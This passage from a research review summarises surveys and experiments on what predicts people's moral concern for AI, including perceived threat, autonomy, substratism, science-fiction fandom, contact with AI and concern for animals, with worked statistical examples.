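A person's attitudes toward other humans and toward machines could also move in opposite directions, rather than going together or being unrelated, as assumed so far. Pauketat and Anthis mention a 2020 suggestion by Jackson, Castelo and Gray that interacting with robots could create a common bond among humans and so reduce prejudice between human groups.

For example, two factory workers of different religions might distrust each other. When robots join the assembly line, the workers may start to see each other as fellow humans and the robots as outsiders. They would become less prejudiced against each other, and perhaps colder toward machines.

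This could happen even if prejudiced people are generally colder toward machines, because the suggestion is about how one person changes, while generalized prejudice is about how people differ. The more prejudiced of the two workers might be colder toward robots both before and after the robots arrive. A one-time survey can't detect the change. A better test would randomly assign some people to work with robots and measure attitudes toward both human groups and machines.

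The suggestion is also mainly about relations among humans. Workers can feel closer to each other without giving robots' interests any less weight. Robots might also have the opposite effect. If they leave fewer jobs, workers may compete for those that remain and resent each other more. A companion chatbot that someone talks to alone may not prompt any comparison between humans and machines.

In the 2022 survey, people who identified as global citizens were, if anything, slightly less inclined to exclude AIs from considerations of fairness (β = −.16), although this was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .061). We might expect the opposite if a strong bond with humanity as a whole made people exclude machines. But the global citizenship questions also covered a sense of responsibility for global issues, which may reflect broad moral concern more than loyalty to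 the human species, so we can't infer from them how people who felt united with other humans specifically against machines would respond.

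## Perceived threat from AI

A factory worker who sees robots as dangerous competitors may resent them and care less about their interests, even if he doesn't think they are inferior. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of threat that one group can seem to pose to another. Realistic threat is a perceived danger to jobs, resources or safety. Identity threat, also called symbolic threat, is a perceived danger to what makes a group, in this case humans, distinctive.

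For example, a translator who is losing clients to a translation program perceives a realistic threat. A poet perceives an identity threat if she keeps all her readers but feels that human creativity is less special now that programs write moving poems.

In their 2022 survey, Pauketat and Anthis measured each kind of threat by asking respondents to rate statements from 1 to 7. One statement about realistic threat was that the growing use of robots "is causing more job loss for humans". One about identity threat was that advances in robot technology challenge "the very essence of what it means to be human".

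The researchers dropped one statement from each scale because it didn't fit well with the others. One was that robots and AIs should eventually be entitled to share humanity's resources, and the other was that they should be able to evolve independently of humanity. A person might reject both because she feels threatened, or because she doesn't think AIs are entitled to anything. If these statements had stayed in, threat and low moral concern would have been correlated partly because the scales overlapped, so dropping them probably made the survey a fairer test of the link.

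People can fear something and still feel moral concern for it. A hiker who is terrified of bears can still think it wrong to torture one. But fear could reduce concern, for instance because people find it easier to harm a rival if they ignore its interests. Concern could also increase fear, since someone who thinks AIs may one day deserve a share of resources has more reason to worry about having to give some up.

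### Robots that disobey or outperform people

In an experiment reported in *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. Some participants learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others learned that the robots could only follow commands. The first group perceived more realistic threat and more identity threat from robots in general. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of the differences in attitudes and opposition to research, and realistic threat often accounted for more.

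The description combined autonomy with disobedience, and the two may have different effects. A vacuum cleaner that plans its own route but stops when told to is somewhat autonomous, but few people would find it frightening.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, varied how capable and human-like a robot seemed. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. The robot was either NAO, a small humanoid, or Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair and skin designed to look like the engineer who built it. The robot described its ability to lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems. In half of the videos, the robot and the narrator also claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at these tasks.

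When participants were told that the robots outperformed humans, those who saw the android found robots more threatening than those who saw NAO. When they weren't told this, there was no significant difference. The finding therefore doesn't show that superior ability is threatening by itself, only in combination with a human-like appearance. Yogeeswaran and colleagues argue that people don't see a superior machine as competition if it is clearly different from a human.

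Different beliefs about the two robots' abilities probably don't explain the result. In a pilot study, 85 people gave the android and NAO almost the same ratings for physical ability (5.7 out of 7 for both) and similar ratings for mental ability (6.0 and 5.8). But the experiment used only one robot of each kind, so people may have reacted to something peculiar to that android, such as its being a copy of a particular man.

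Neither experiment examined moral concern. Opposition to robotics research is a poor substitute, because someone might oppose the research to prevent robots from suffering.

### Two meanings of "suppressor"

Perceived threat could be a "suppressor" in two senses. In the everyday sense, it would lower moral concern for AI. In the statistical sense, it would hide how strongly another predictor is related to moral concern, so including threat in a regression would make that predictor's coefficient larger.

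Perceived threat could hide the influence of perceived mind on moral concern. Someone who starts to think that a chatbot has a will of its own has a new reason to treat it well, but also a new reason to fear it. If fear lowers their concern, it will offset some of the increase that came from perceiving a mind.

Suppose that, in an invented survey, perceived mind correlates at .50 with moral concern and at .30 with threat, while threat correlates at −.20 with concern. With two predictors, we can calculate the standardized regression coefficients directly from these correlations:

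Perceived mind: (.50 − .30 × (−.20)) / (1 − .30²) = .56 / .91 = .62

Threat: (−.20 − .30 × .50) / (1 − .30²) = −.35 / .91 = −.38

Among people who feel equally threatened, one standard deviation more of perceived mind therefore goes with .62 standard deviations more concern. The simple correlation is only .50 because people who see more mind also tend to feel more threatened, which lowers the correlation by about .12 (.30 × .38). Threat alone explains only 4% of the variance in concern, but adding it to perceived mind raises the variance explained from 25% to 38%.

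In this example, threat is a statistical suppressor, and the numbers are what we would expect if it also lowers concern. A variable can lower concern without being a suppressor. If threat were unrelated to perceived mind, its coefficient would still be −.20, but the coefficient for perceived mind would stay at .50 whether or not the model included threat.

A correlation of zero between threat and concern also wouldn't show that threat is irrelevant. If we change the −.20 in the example to zero, the coefficient for threat is still negative, at −.16. Researchers who want to know whether threat lowers concern should therefore compare people who see the same amount of mind in AIs. Even then, the coefficient wouldn't prove that threat is the cause, since people who already dislike AIs may both fear them and deny that they matter.

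### Weak results in the 2022 survey

Pauketat and Anthis expected people who felt more threatened to show less moral concern, but threat predicted very little once they controlled for other characteristics. The table shows the standardized coefficients for three main outcomes.

| Outcome | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind in future AIs | −.10 | .13 |
| Breadth of the moral circle | .02 | .07 |
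| Exclusion of AIs from fairness | .06 | .01 |

None of these was significant after correction for multiple tests. The result for exclusion is the most relevant. Each additional point of realistic threat was associated with 0.07 points more exclusion on a seven-point scale, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.19, which counts against a large direct effect.

The survey is still a poor test of suppression. Pauketat and Anthis treated perceived mind as an outcome, so their regressions for exclusion and the moral circle didn't compare people who saw the same amount of mind in AIs. But the coefficient of .13 is weak evidence that people who expect AIs to have minds also feel that human distinctiveness is at risk, which is one of the conditions for suppression.

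The regressions held substratism fixed, which may have hidden some of the influence of threat. Scores on the eight-item scale in *Substratism* correlated with perceived threat from AI, possibly because people who fear AIs come to see silicon minds as less important. Suppose threat correlates at .30 with substratism, substratism correlates at .70 with excluding AIs from fairness, and threat affects exclusion only by increasing substratism. Threat would then correlate at .21 with exclusion, but its coefficient would be zero with substratism held fixed. Substratism could also increase perceived threat, since people who look down on AIs may be quicker to believe that AIs are dangerous.

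The low reliability of the identity threat scale, mentioned earlier, is another reason for caution. It was .50, compared with .91 for the measure of exclusion, so a true correlation of .30 between the two attitudes would appear in the survey as about

.30 × √(.50 × .91) = .20

The realistic threat scale was more reliable (.72), so the same true correlation would appear as about .24. A correlation of .20 would be statistically significant in a sample of 282 people, so unreliability alone probably didn't hide a moderate relationship. But it could have hidden a weak one, because a true correlation of .15 with identity threat would appear as about .10, which would not be significant.

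Low reliability can also mean that a scale measures more than one attitude. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that identity threat from AI may be more than one attitude. For example, someone might be disturbed by robots that look human but not by programs that write poetry.

The researchers also tested whether moral concern might be highest at moderate levels of threat. People who feel no threat may see AIs as mere tools, and people who feel a great deal may be hostile, while those in between may take AIs seriously without hostility. A linear analysis would miss this pattern. Identity threat had a curved relationship with four outcomes, including exclusion and support for AI rights policies, but realistic threat had no curved relationship with any outcome. The researchers concluded that there was no clear overall pattern.

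Finally, threat may affect moral concern for AI only when something brings the threat to mind. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that people may think of AIs as harmless until they read, for example, that AIs are replacing human workers.

### An assistant with a will of its own

Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments on Corion, the invented artificial assistant, with 2,702 participants in total. The experiments measured both perceived threat and moral concern after participants read a description of an AI. In the second experiment, described earlier, Corion had either both senses and moods or neither.

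The first experiment varied autonomy instead. Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently. In one example, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then stopped its math calculations to read about wind and heat. Other participants read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a new calculation. The third and fourth experiments varied both autonomy and sentience, so Corion had both, only one or neither.

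The researchers measured perceived threat by agreement with three statements, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. One of their measures of moral concern was agreement with statements about how people should treat AIs, such as that AIs deserve respect. The table shows how much each description raised the two scores, in standard deviations. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximations calculated from the published test statistics.

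| Description | Experiment | Participants | Moral concern | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 254 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Autonomous | 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Autonomous | 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentient | 2 | 256 | 0.24 (p = .054) | 0.32 |
| Sentient | 3 | 741 | 0.41 | not significant |
| Sentient | 4 | 1,451 | 0.28 | not significant |

Describing Corion as autonomous raised both moral concern and perceived harm in every experiment, so perceived threat and moral concern are not simply opposite ends of one attitude. But the effects were small, and the effect on perceived harm in the largest experiment was barely significant (p = .043).

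These results are compatible with threat lowering concern. If it does, autonomy would have raised concern even more had it not also produced fear. The experiments can't show whether this is true because they didn't vary threat separately. A researcher could vary it by telling some participants that an autonomous Corion has a reliable off switch and telling others that it doesn't. If threat lowers concern, the first group should show more concern. The researcher should also check that the off switch didn't make Corion seem less autonomous.

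Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, where participants were not told whether it was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people assume a sentient machine is also autonomous and feel threatened by its autonomy. The autonomy ratings support this. Describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by 1.6 standard deviations in the second experiment, but by only about 0.4 in the last two, where participants were also told whether it was autonomous. The researchers also mention that the third experiment's results may have differed because it took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people were reading different news about AI.

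Autonomy would plausibly be more threatening than feeling for two reasons. An AI with its own goals may act against ours, whereas one that only feels pain is not obviously dangerous. Pauketat and colleagues also describe research suggesting that people feel more threatened when non-humans have capacities usually seen as uniquely human, such as autonomy, than when they have capacities that humans share with animals such as chickens, like feeling pain. The first reason concerns realistic threat and the second identity threat. The Corion experiments can't distinguish between them, because the statements about harm didn't specify what kind of harm AIs might do.

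All participants also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues could stop. This may have made the effects of autonomy larger than they would be for an AI that nobody mistreats. People may feel sorrier for an overworked assistant if it has goals of its own, but they may also expect it to rebel.

The researchers also asked about support for banning advanced AI developments, such as AI-enhanced humans. People who thought AIs were more harmful were more likely to support such bans (correlations ranged from .45 to .58). Describing Corion as autonomous never changed support, while describing it as sentient increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Support for bans may depend mostly on people's general view of AI, which a short description of one assistant is unlikely to change.

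### Protection and prohibition

Perceived threat and moral concern also rose together in the American public. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) compared the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS, a national survey of attitudes toward AI, and found that agreement with all three statements about threat had increased significantly.

| Robots and AIs may be harmful to | 2021 | 2023 |
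|---|---|---|
| Future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

The index of moral concern for 11 kinds of AI also rose, as did concern for each kind except video game characters. The increases were small. Concern for exact digital copies of human brains, for example, rose from 3.33 to 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. The first report on the 2023 wave identified an increase only for animal-like companion robots, perhaps because the two analyses used different statistical tests or corrections. Agreement with general statements, such as that sentient AIs deserve respect, didn't change significantly.

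Growing fear of AI evidently didn't cause a large drop in average moral concern. But each wave surveyed different people, so these averages can't show whether the people who became more afraid also became more concerned. Perceived mind also rose over the same period, with the average rating of AIs' capacity to have feelings increasing from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100. This could have raised concern while fear lowered it, as in the invented example of suppression.

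Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question about the 11 kinds of AI. It asked how much "moral concern" they thought they should show for each kind, which they may have taken to mean how much they should worry about that kind of AI. If so, the index would rise as people became more afraid of AI, even if they cared no more about AIs' interests. This would also explain why the index rose while agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect did not.

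Most people support both protecting sentient AIs and banning their development. In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that 58% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, well above the median forecast of 24%. They also found that 68% wanted sentient AIs protected from physical damage without their consent, and 82% wanted them protected from people who would intentionally cause them pain.

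Support for the ban rose to 61.5% in the main 2023 wave, though Anthis and colleagues report that the increase narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In another sample later that year, 69.5% supported it. That survey focused more on risks to humans, which may have made people more cautious.

If 58% of a group want a ban and 82% want protection from deliberate cruelty, at least 40% must want both. The 40% figure is only approximate for the AIMS survey, because each percentage excludes people who had no opinion on that question.

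These two views are consistent. A person can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still want to protect the ones that already exist. Some supporters of a ban on sentient AI may similarly want to prevent suffering, though others may want to protect humans.

Many people who would protect sentient AIs also want to keep control of them. In 2021, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 80% that AIs should be subservient to humans, so at least about 55% must have agreed with both. People also give human safety a much higher priority than AI welfare. In the additional 2023 sample, 72% called the safety of AI one of the most important issues in the world, while 30% said this about the welfare of AIs.

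All of this evidence predates the widely reported AI incidents of mid-2026, which may have made AI seem more threatening. If fear lowers moral concern for AIs, that concern may have fallen. But the incidents may also have made AIs seem more autonomous, and in the Corion experiments autonomy raised both moral concern and fear. To find out whether the people who became most afraid lost the most moral concern, researchers would need to resurvey people whose attitudes they had measured before the incidents.

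## Which predictors hold up when tested together

Many of the predictors described so far overlap. Someone who gives machines less moral weight because they are made of silicon probably also feels little warmth toward them and sees little connection between machines and people. All three attitudes might therefore correlate with moral concern even if only one influenced it, so researchers need to test them together.

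In their 2022 survey, Pauketat and Anthis tested 16 psychological predictors this way, along with background characteristics such as age and politics.

### Six steps

The researchers added the predictors to each regression in six steps. They reasoned that emotions and attitudes toward technology build on broader beliefs and norms, which in turn build on more basic traits and identities. The table shows how many percentage points of variance each step added for three outcomes. (The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

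| Step | Predictors added | Perceived mind in future AIs | Breadth of the moral circle | Exclusion of AIs from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, gender, race, income, education, diet, religion, politics, contact with AI | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | Thinking about the future, thinking abstractly | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Social dominance orientation (SDO), science-fiction fan identity | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | Human-centric norms, anthropomorphism, global citizenship, openness to experience, techno-animism | 12 | 5 | 21 |
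| 5 | Affinity for technology, substratism, human-AI overlap, realistic threat, identity threat | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | Positive emotions, negative emotions | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| | All predictors | 44 | 17 | 70 |

The published coefficient for each predictor comes from the step at which it entered, so it controls only for predictors in that step and earlier ones. The order therefore matters, as the five invented people in the first section show. When we started with their belief that AI can feel and then added liking science fiction, the second predictor explained only one more percentage point of the variance and had a coefficient of .17. If we enter liking science fiction first, with the same answers, it explains 49 points and its coefficient is .70.

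In the survey, science-fiction fan identity entered the model at the third step, before techno-animism, substratism and emotions, so its coefficient at that step may include some of their influence. That is appropriate if science fiction makes people less substratist and therefore more concerned about AIs. But if people become science-fiction fans because they already feel warmly toward AIs, the coefficient overstates science fiction's influence.

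Positive emotions entered last, so they could explain only what the other predictors had not. Comparing coefficients from the final step would be fairer, and other researchers could do this because Pauketat and Anthis released their data.

### Which results survived correction

The three regressions produced 90 coefficients, of which 21 were significant at the usual cutoff of p < .05. If no predictor were related to the outcomes, about four or five would be significant by chance. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, 15 remained significant. The table shows these 15 in bold, along with some weaker results.

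| Predictor | Perceived mind in future AIs | Breadth of the moral circle | Exclusion of AIs from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | **−.30** | −.18 | **.48** |
| Science-fiction fan identity | **.30** | .07 | **−.36** |
| Techno-animism | **.28** | .02 | **−.38** |
| Positive emotions | **.19** | .08 | **−.29** |
| Contact with AI | **.19** | .07 | **−.19** |
| Human-AI overlap | **.18** | .00 | **−.15** |
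| Human-centric norms | −.03 | −.09 | **.15** |
| Global citizenship | .16 | **.23** | −.16 |
| Thinking abstractly | −.01 | **.19** | .00 |
| Anthropomorphism | .08 | .07 | −.07 |
| SDO | −.10 | −.02 | .02 |
| Negative emotions | −.01 | .09 | −.05 |

The first four predictors are the strongest overall. According to the published test statistics, substratism explained about 14 percentage points of the variance in exclusion beyond the other predictors in its own and earlier steps. The figure was about 11 points for science-fiction fan identity, 9 for techno-animism and 5 for positive emotions. Substratism's lead is partly circular because its scale includes a statement very close to the outcome.

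Human-AI overlap is how connected people think humans and AIs are. Participants rated it by choosing one of seven pairs of circles, which ranged from not touching to overlapping almost completely. Human-centric norms are respondents' beliefs about other people, such as that most people who are important to them eat meat or think robots can't have feelings. People who reported such norms were more inclined to exclude AIs, perhaps because they had adopted their friends' views or assumed their friends agreed with them.

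None of the four strongest predictors had a reliable relationship with the breadth of the moral circle. People tended to have broader circles if they identified as global citizens or thought abstractly, for example by describing eating as "getting nutrition" rather than "chewing and swallowing". This makes sense because ten of the 12 entities on the moral circle scale were not machines. Feeling responsible for global issues might lead someone to care about refugees, while loving stories about robots gives them no particular reason to.

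Anthropomorphism was a weaker predictor than earlier research had suggested. This may be partly because techno-animism, which probably overlaps with it, entered the analysis at the same step. Anthropomorphism did predict how much mind people saw in current AIs and how much they valued current AIs' feelings, perhaps because the questionnaire asks about the average robot or computer, which respondents probably take to mean today's machines.

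Anthropomorphism's coefficient for predicting exclusion is near zero, but a modest relationship is still possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.18 to .04, so anthropomorphism could influence exclusion about as strongly as human-AI overlap does, or not at all.

### Why science-fiction fans show more concern

Pauketat and Anthis measured whether people saw themselves as science-fiction fans, with statements like "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan." They didn't measure how many novels people had read or which films they had seen. Someone who often reads about robots but dislikes the label "fan" could therefore score lower than a proud fan of a series about space battles.

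The researchers suggest that stories could increase concern in several ways. A novel may persuade its readers directly, or lead them to identify with an android and see events from its point of view. Spending time with fictional AIs may also give people practice in treating machines socially. But a one-time survey can't show that the stories came before the concern.

The survey is evidence against two simpler explanations, that science-fiction fans just like technology and that they come across AI more often. Affinity for technology, measured by statements such as "I relate well to technology and machines," had almost no relationship with exclusion (β = −.04) once the model included fan identity and the other predictors. The researchers had also already controlled for contact with AI, including AI in the media, when they added fan identity.

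A third explanation, that fans are more open-minded or imaginative, is harder to rule out. Openness to experience predicted almost nothing, but the survey measured it with only two questions. Answers to the two correlated at .39, which implies a reliability of about .56. A better measure of imagination might show that it explains part of the link.

Fans may also have pictured different machines than other people did when they read the survey's broad definition of AIs. A fan might have thought of a loyal android from a film, while someone else thought of a program that sorts email, so their answers could differ even if they agreed about both machines. Pauketat and Anthis propose asking about AIs in an ordinary setting, such as the next version of a home assistant. If fans and other people then gave similar answers, the difference in 2022 probably came from what they imagined.

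### Whether positive feelings cause concern or belong to it

People who felt more positive emotions toward robots and AIs were less inclined to exclude AIs, even after the researchers controlled for every other predictor. The researchers measured these emotions by averaging how much respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement people said they felt.

But some of these emotions are hard to separate from moral concern. Pauketat and Anthis define compassion as a response to others' suffering together with a motivation to help, so someone who feels it toward an AI presumably already thinks the AI can suffer and that its suffering matters. Respect also overlaps with moral concern, because agreeing that sentient AIs deserve respect is counted in the AIMS survey as a sign of moral concern.

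Unlike compassion, awe and excitement don't already contain moral concern. A person can be excited about a new phone or awed by a rocket launch without thinking that either has interests. If these two emotions predicted concern as strongly as compassion did, that result would therefore be more informative than the one for compassion.

The researchers suggest that encouraging positive emotions could increase moral concern. Their evidence is a correlation, which would also appear if concern produced the emotions. They also admit that participants may have projected their feelings onto unfamiliar questions about AIs. Participants rated their emotions shortly before answering the questions about moral concern, so someone who had just reported admiring AIs might have inferred that she must also favor treating them fairly. An experiment could address this by showing some people a robot doing something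 impressive and others the same robot doing something dull, then measuring concern without asking about emotions first.

Negative emotions such as disgust, anger and fear barely predicted moral concern for AI. People who exclude AIs from considerations of fairness may therefore more often be indifferent to them than hostile. However, the researchers controlled for perceived threat, which could have accounted for some of the influence of fear.

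### Who would grant robots rights

For *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) surveyed 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia in 2020 and 2021. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they opposed or favored each of 20 rights for robots. They also judged 21 possible reasons for granting rights, such as robots feeling pain, and said what they thought future robots would be capable of.

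A factor analysis divided most of the rights into two groups. Sociopolitical rights, such as voting, owning property and not being permanently shut down, averaged 3.5. The second group, mostly practical rights such as access to energy and updates, averaged 5.0. Support for the practical rights is weak evidence of moral concern, since a person can want a robot to get its updates for the same reason she wants her car serviced. Even the right not to be abused was in this group, and the researchers suspect that respondents saw abuse as damage to someone's property.

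The researchers then sorted people into three clusters by their views on rights and the reasons for granting them. The table shows each cluster's average support for sociopolitical rights and its members' beliefs about what future robots will be able to do, with higher scores meaning greater capacity.

| | Most willing (99 people) | In between (245) | Least willing (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |
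| Robots' capacity to feel | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Robots' capacity to think | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Robots' capacity to perceive and communicate | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 |

People who were more willing to grant rights expected more of robots in every respect. The clusters differed least on perceiving and communicating, which even the most reluctant cluster expected robots to do well. This fits other evidence that people show more concern for machines when they attribute more mind to them.

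De Graaf and colleagues also ran separate regressions within each cluster. In the middle cluster, support for sociopolitical rights depended on the belief that robots will have feelings (β = .44). In the other two, it depended more on the belief that robots will be able to think (β = .42 among the most willing and .54 among the least willing). This may mean that different people need different kinds of evidence before they grant rights to a machine.

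There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, the researchers sorted people into clusters partly by their support for rights and then ran a separate regression in each cluster, which removed most of the differences they wanted to explain. Based on the averages and standard deviations they report, about 64% of the variance in support for sociopolitical rights lies between the clusters, so the separate regressions can't explain it. Second, they used a stepwise procedure, which keeps whichever predictors fit the sample best and so tends to include some that fit by chance. A single regression on all 439 people would be easier to compare with the 2022 survey by Pauketat and Anthis, but it wouldn't settle whether science fiction, substratism or positive emotions matter in other countries, because De Graaf and colleagues didn't measure them.

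### Age, politics and religion

Younger people seem to show somewhat more concern. In an additional analysis by Pauketat and Anthis, people aged 18 to 25 and 26 to 41 averaged about 4.8 out of 7 on excluding AIs from fairness, compared with 5.5 for those aged 42 to 57 and 5.7 for those aged 58 to 76. Younger people were also more supportive of AI rights policies. The four generations did not differ significantly in the breadth of their moral circles or in how much they donated.

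These differences are small (generation accounted for about 4% of the variance in exclusion), and the oldest group had only 22 people. When the researchers controlled for the other background characteristics, age no longer significantly predicted exclusion (β = .12), and its relationship with perceived mind in future AIs (−.15) wasn't significant after correction. Part of the age difference may therefore come from other differences between young and old people, such as how often they encounter AI.

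Larger samples also show an age gap in beliefs about sentience. In the main 2023 wave of AIMS, Anthis and colleagues found that 25.6% of people aged 18 to 35 thought some existing AIs were sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older. De Graaf and colleagues found that people aged 55 or older were overrepresented in the group least willing to grant rights. But none of these surveys can show whether people become more skeptical as they age or people born earlier have always been more skeptical.

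More conservative participants in the 2022 survey were slightly more inclined to exclude AIs (β = .17), but the association was not quite significant after correction (p = .055). Politics had almost no relationship with the other two outcomes. Since most of the sample was liberal, the survey might have missed a larger difference between liberals and conservatives.

Being religious predicted none of the three outcomes. The researchers compared religious people with everyone else, which is a crude test because religions differ in how they regard non-human things. A Shinto believer who thinks objects can have spirits and a Christian who thinks only humans have souls would both count as religious, and any opposite effects of their beliefs would cancel out.

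Gender also made little difference in the 2022 survey and in the clusters that De Graaf and colleagues identified. Exploratory analyses of AIMS did find gender differences on some questions, possibly because its larger samples can detect smaller differences.

### Contact with AI

People who encountered AI more often, in person or in the media, saw more mind in future AIs and were less inclined to exclude AIs from fairness. Anthis and colleagues report something similar in the AIMS survey, where experience with AI, such as owning AI devices and following AI in the media, was the strongest predictor of people's attitudes. This agreement is valuable because AIMS used much larger samples that matched the American population.

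An earlier study that Anthis and colleagues describe had similar results. In 2018, Spence and colleagues showed 167 students a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. Almost half (46%) said they would sign, and those who had interacted with robots before were more willing. It made no difference whether the human or the robot asked.

Familiarity may increase concern, because people often come to like things they see repeatedly. But people who like AI also have more reason to buy AI devices and watch films about robots. Anthis and colleagues mention exposure and an underlying personality trait, such as openness to experience, as possible explanations.

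Contact with AI does not seem to be enough on its own to produce moral concern for it. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers and the American public in support for protecting, for their own sake, the welfare of AIs with subjective experience. The researchers were less supportive of rights to energy, maintenance and self-development (35% compared with 49%). They may know too much about how the systems work to respond to them as other people do. Professional training is also a very different kind of contact from owning a robot or chatting with a program, and the two groups differ in education and many other respects.

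The type of contact probably matters too. The 2022 survey used a single score for using AI, reading about it and watching it on a screen. Someone who watched a film about a lonely robot could therefore get the same score as someone frustrated by an automated phone menu, although only the film encourages sympathy for a machine.

### Differences between countries

In the study by De Graaf and colleagues, Americans were overrepresented in the group most willing to grant rights, Asians in the middle group and Europeans in the least willing group. Differences between the samples, rather than culture, may explain this. The researchers surveyed the Americans a year before the others, recruited the Asian participants through a different website, and required only the Europeans and Asians to pass an English test, which excluded 72 of the 172 Europeans. The samples also differed in age and education.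 De Graaf and colleagues consider a cultural interpretation premature and cite earlier research that found no strong differences between American and Japanese attitudes toward robots.

Anthis and colleagues describe a study by Castelo and Sarvary in which making a robot more human-like made Americans uncomfortable but had no such effect on Japanese participants. If moral concern varies between countries in the same way, a predictor that works in one country could fail in another, even if average concern is the same in both. The study is only weak evidence for this, however, because it measured comfort rather than moral concern.

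### How far the 2022 results reach

The 283 participants in the 2022 survey were mostly liberal Americans who answered on a single occasion. The researchers shortened many of the scales to save time, and some measured attitudes poorly. The scale for human-centric norms, for example, had a reliability of only .55. Controlling for a poorly measured attitude removes only part of its influence, so the coefficients for other predictors, such as techno-animism or substratism, may still include some of it.

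A habit of agreeing with statements could also distort the results. Agreeing that fairness applies to AIs lowers a person's exclusion score, while agreeing with statements about science fiction and techno-animism raises their scores on those two predictors. People who agree with everything would therefore make both predictors look stronger than they are. Reassuringly, fan identity and techno-animism also predicted how much mind people saw in future AIs, which participants rated from 0 to 100 rather than by agreeing or disagreeing. The same habit would mostly make substratism look weaker than it is, since agreeing with most of its statements counts as bias against AIs.

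Because the survey took place before ChatGPT, science fiction may have been many participants' main source of ideas about AI. Pauketat and Anthis ask whether being a science fiction fan will still matter once real AIs become more sophisticated and the stories seem less unusual. People who talk to a chatbot every day can base their opinions on those conversations, so science fiction may influence them less. Or it may shape how they interpret the conversations, and fans may be quicker to think that the chatbot means what it says.

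## Whether concern for animals carries over to machines

Pauketat and Anthis tested 16 psychological predictors of moral concern for AI in their 2022 survey, but concern for animals was not one of them. It would be a useful predictor because psychologists have studied attitudes toward animals for much longer than attitudes toward machines. If the same people tend to care about both animals and machines, existing research on who cares about animals could help predict who will care about AI.

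Carry-over is the extension of moral concern from one kind of being, such as animals, to another, such as machines. The idea covers three different claims:

- People who care more about animals also tend to care more about AI.
- When someone comes to care about animals, this leads her to care about AI later.
- A movement on behalf of animals prepares the way for a movement on behalf of AI.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Perhaps tender-hearted people have always felt sorry for both injured birds and broken robots. Concern for animals would then correlate with concern for AI, although neither caused the other. Or perhaps lawyers will win a case for chimpanzees, and other lawyers will later cite the ruling on behalf of an AI. The animal movement would then have helped the AI even if most people who care about chimpanzees don't care about machines.

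Most of the evidence bears only on the first claim, because it comes from surveys that questioned each person once.

### The argument from sentience

The main reason to expect carry-over is an argument with three premises:

1. People care about animals because animals are sentient.
2. People apply this reason consistently, so they would also care about anything else they believed to be sentient.
3. They will come to believe that some machines are sentient.

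If all three are true, people who care about animals will eventually care about some machines too. Someone who stops eating eggs because hens suffer has already accepted the principle that would lead her to care about a suffering machine.

Sentience is one reason people care about animals, but not the only one. In the donation experiment by Caviola and colleagues, people gave more than twice as much to help dogs as to help pigs, and beliefs about how much each can suffer did not fully explain such choices. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis note in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence* that people typically show less concern for pigs than for other animals because they think of pigs as food. A man who loves dogs because they are loyal companions may never have thought about sentience. He might still come to care about a robot for its companionship, without applying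 any principle.

Some evidence suggests that sentience also matters to people when they judge machines. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, respondents in the national AIMS survey generally agreed more with statements in favor of AIs when the statements called the AIs "sentient". But people don't seem to give sentience as much weight in AIs as in animals. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting AIs with subjective experience than for protecting animals. In the 2026 research on substratism, people with higher scores on the eight-item scale were also more likely to put animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and donations. People are often inconsistent about animals too, so we shouldn't assume they will be more consistent about machines.

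It is also uncertain how many people will believe that machines are sentient. In AIMS, 38% of respondents thought AIs could be sentient, 24% thought they never could be, and 38% weren't sure. About 19% thought some AIs already were. The people who believe in machine sentience may not be the ones who care most about animals. The usual reasons for thinking that a hen feels pain include her nervous system, her shared ancestry with us, and behavior that nobody trained her to produce. None of these applies to a chatbot, which learned to talk about pain from human writing. An animal advocate could therefore have no concern for chatbots without being inconsistent.

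Even if each premise is true of many people, all three together may be true of only a few. Suppose that 60% of people who care about animals do so because animals are sentient, that 60% of that group would apply the same reason to machines, and that 38% of those remaining think machines could be sentient. Only about 14% of people who care about animals (.60 × .60 × .38) would have this reason to care about a machine. The first two figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people who accept one premise are no more likely to accept the others. But it shows how concern for animals could carry over to machines in some people and still produce only a weak correlation in a survey.

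### Valuing living nature

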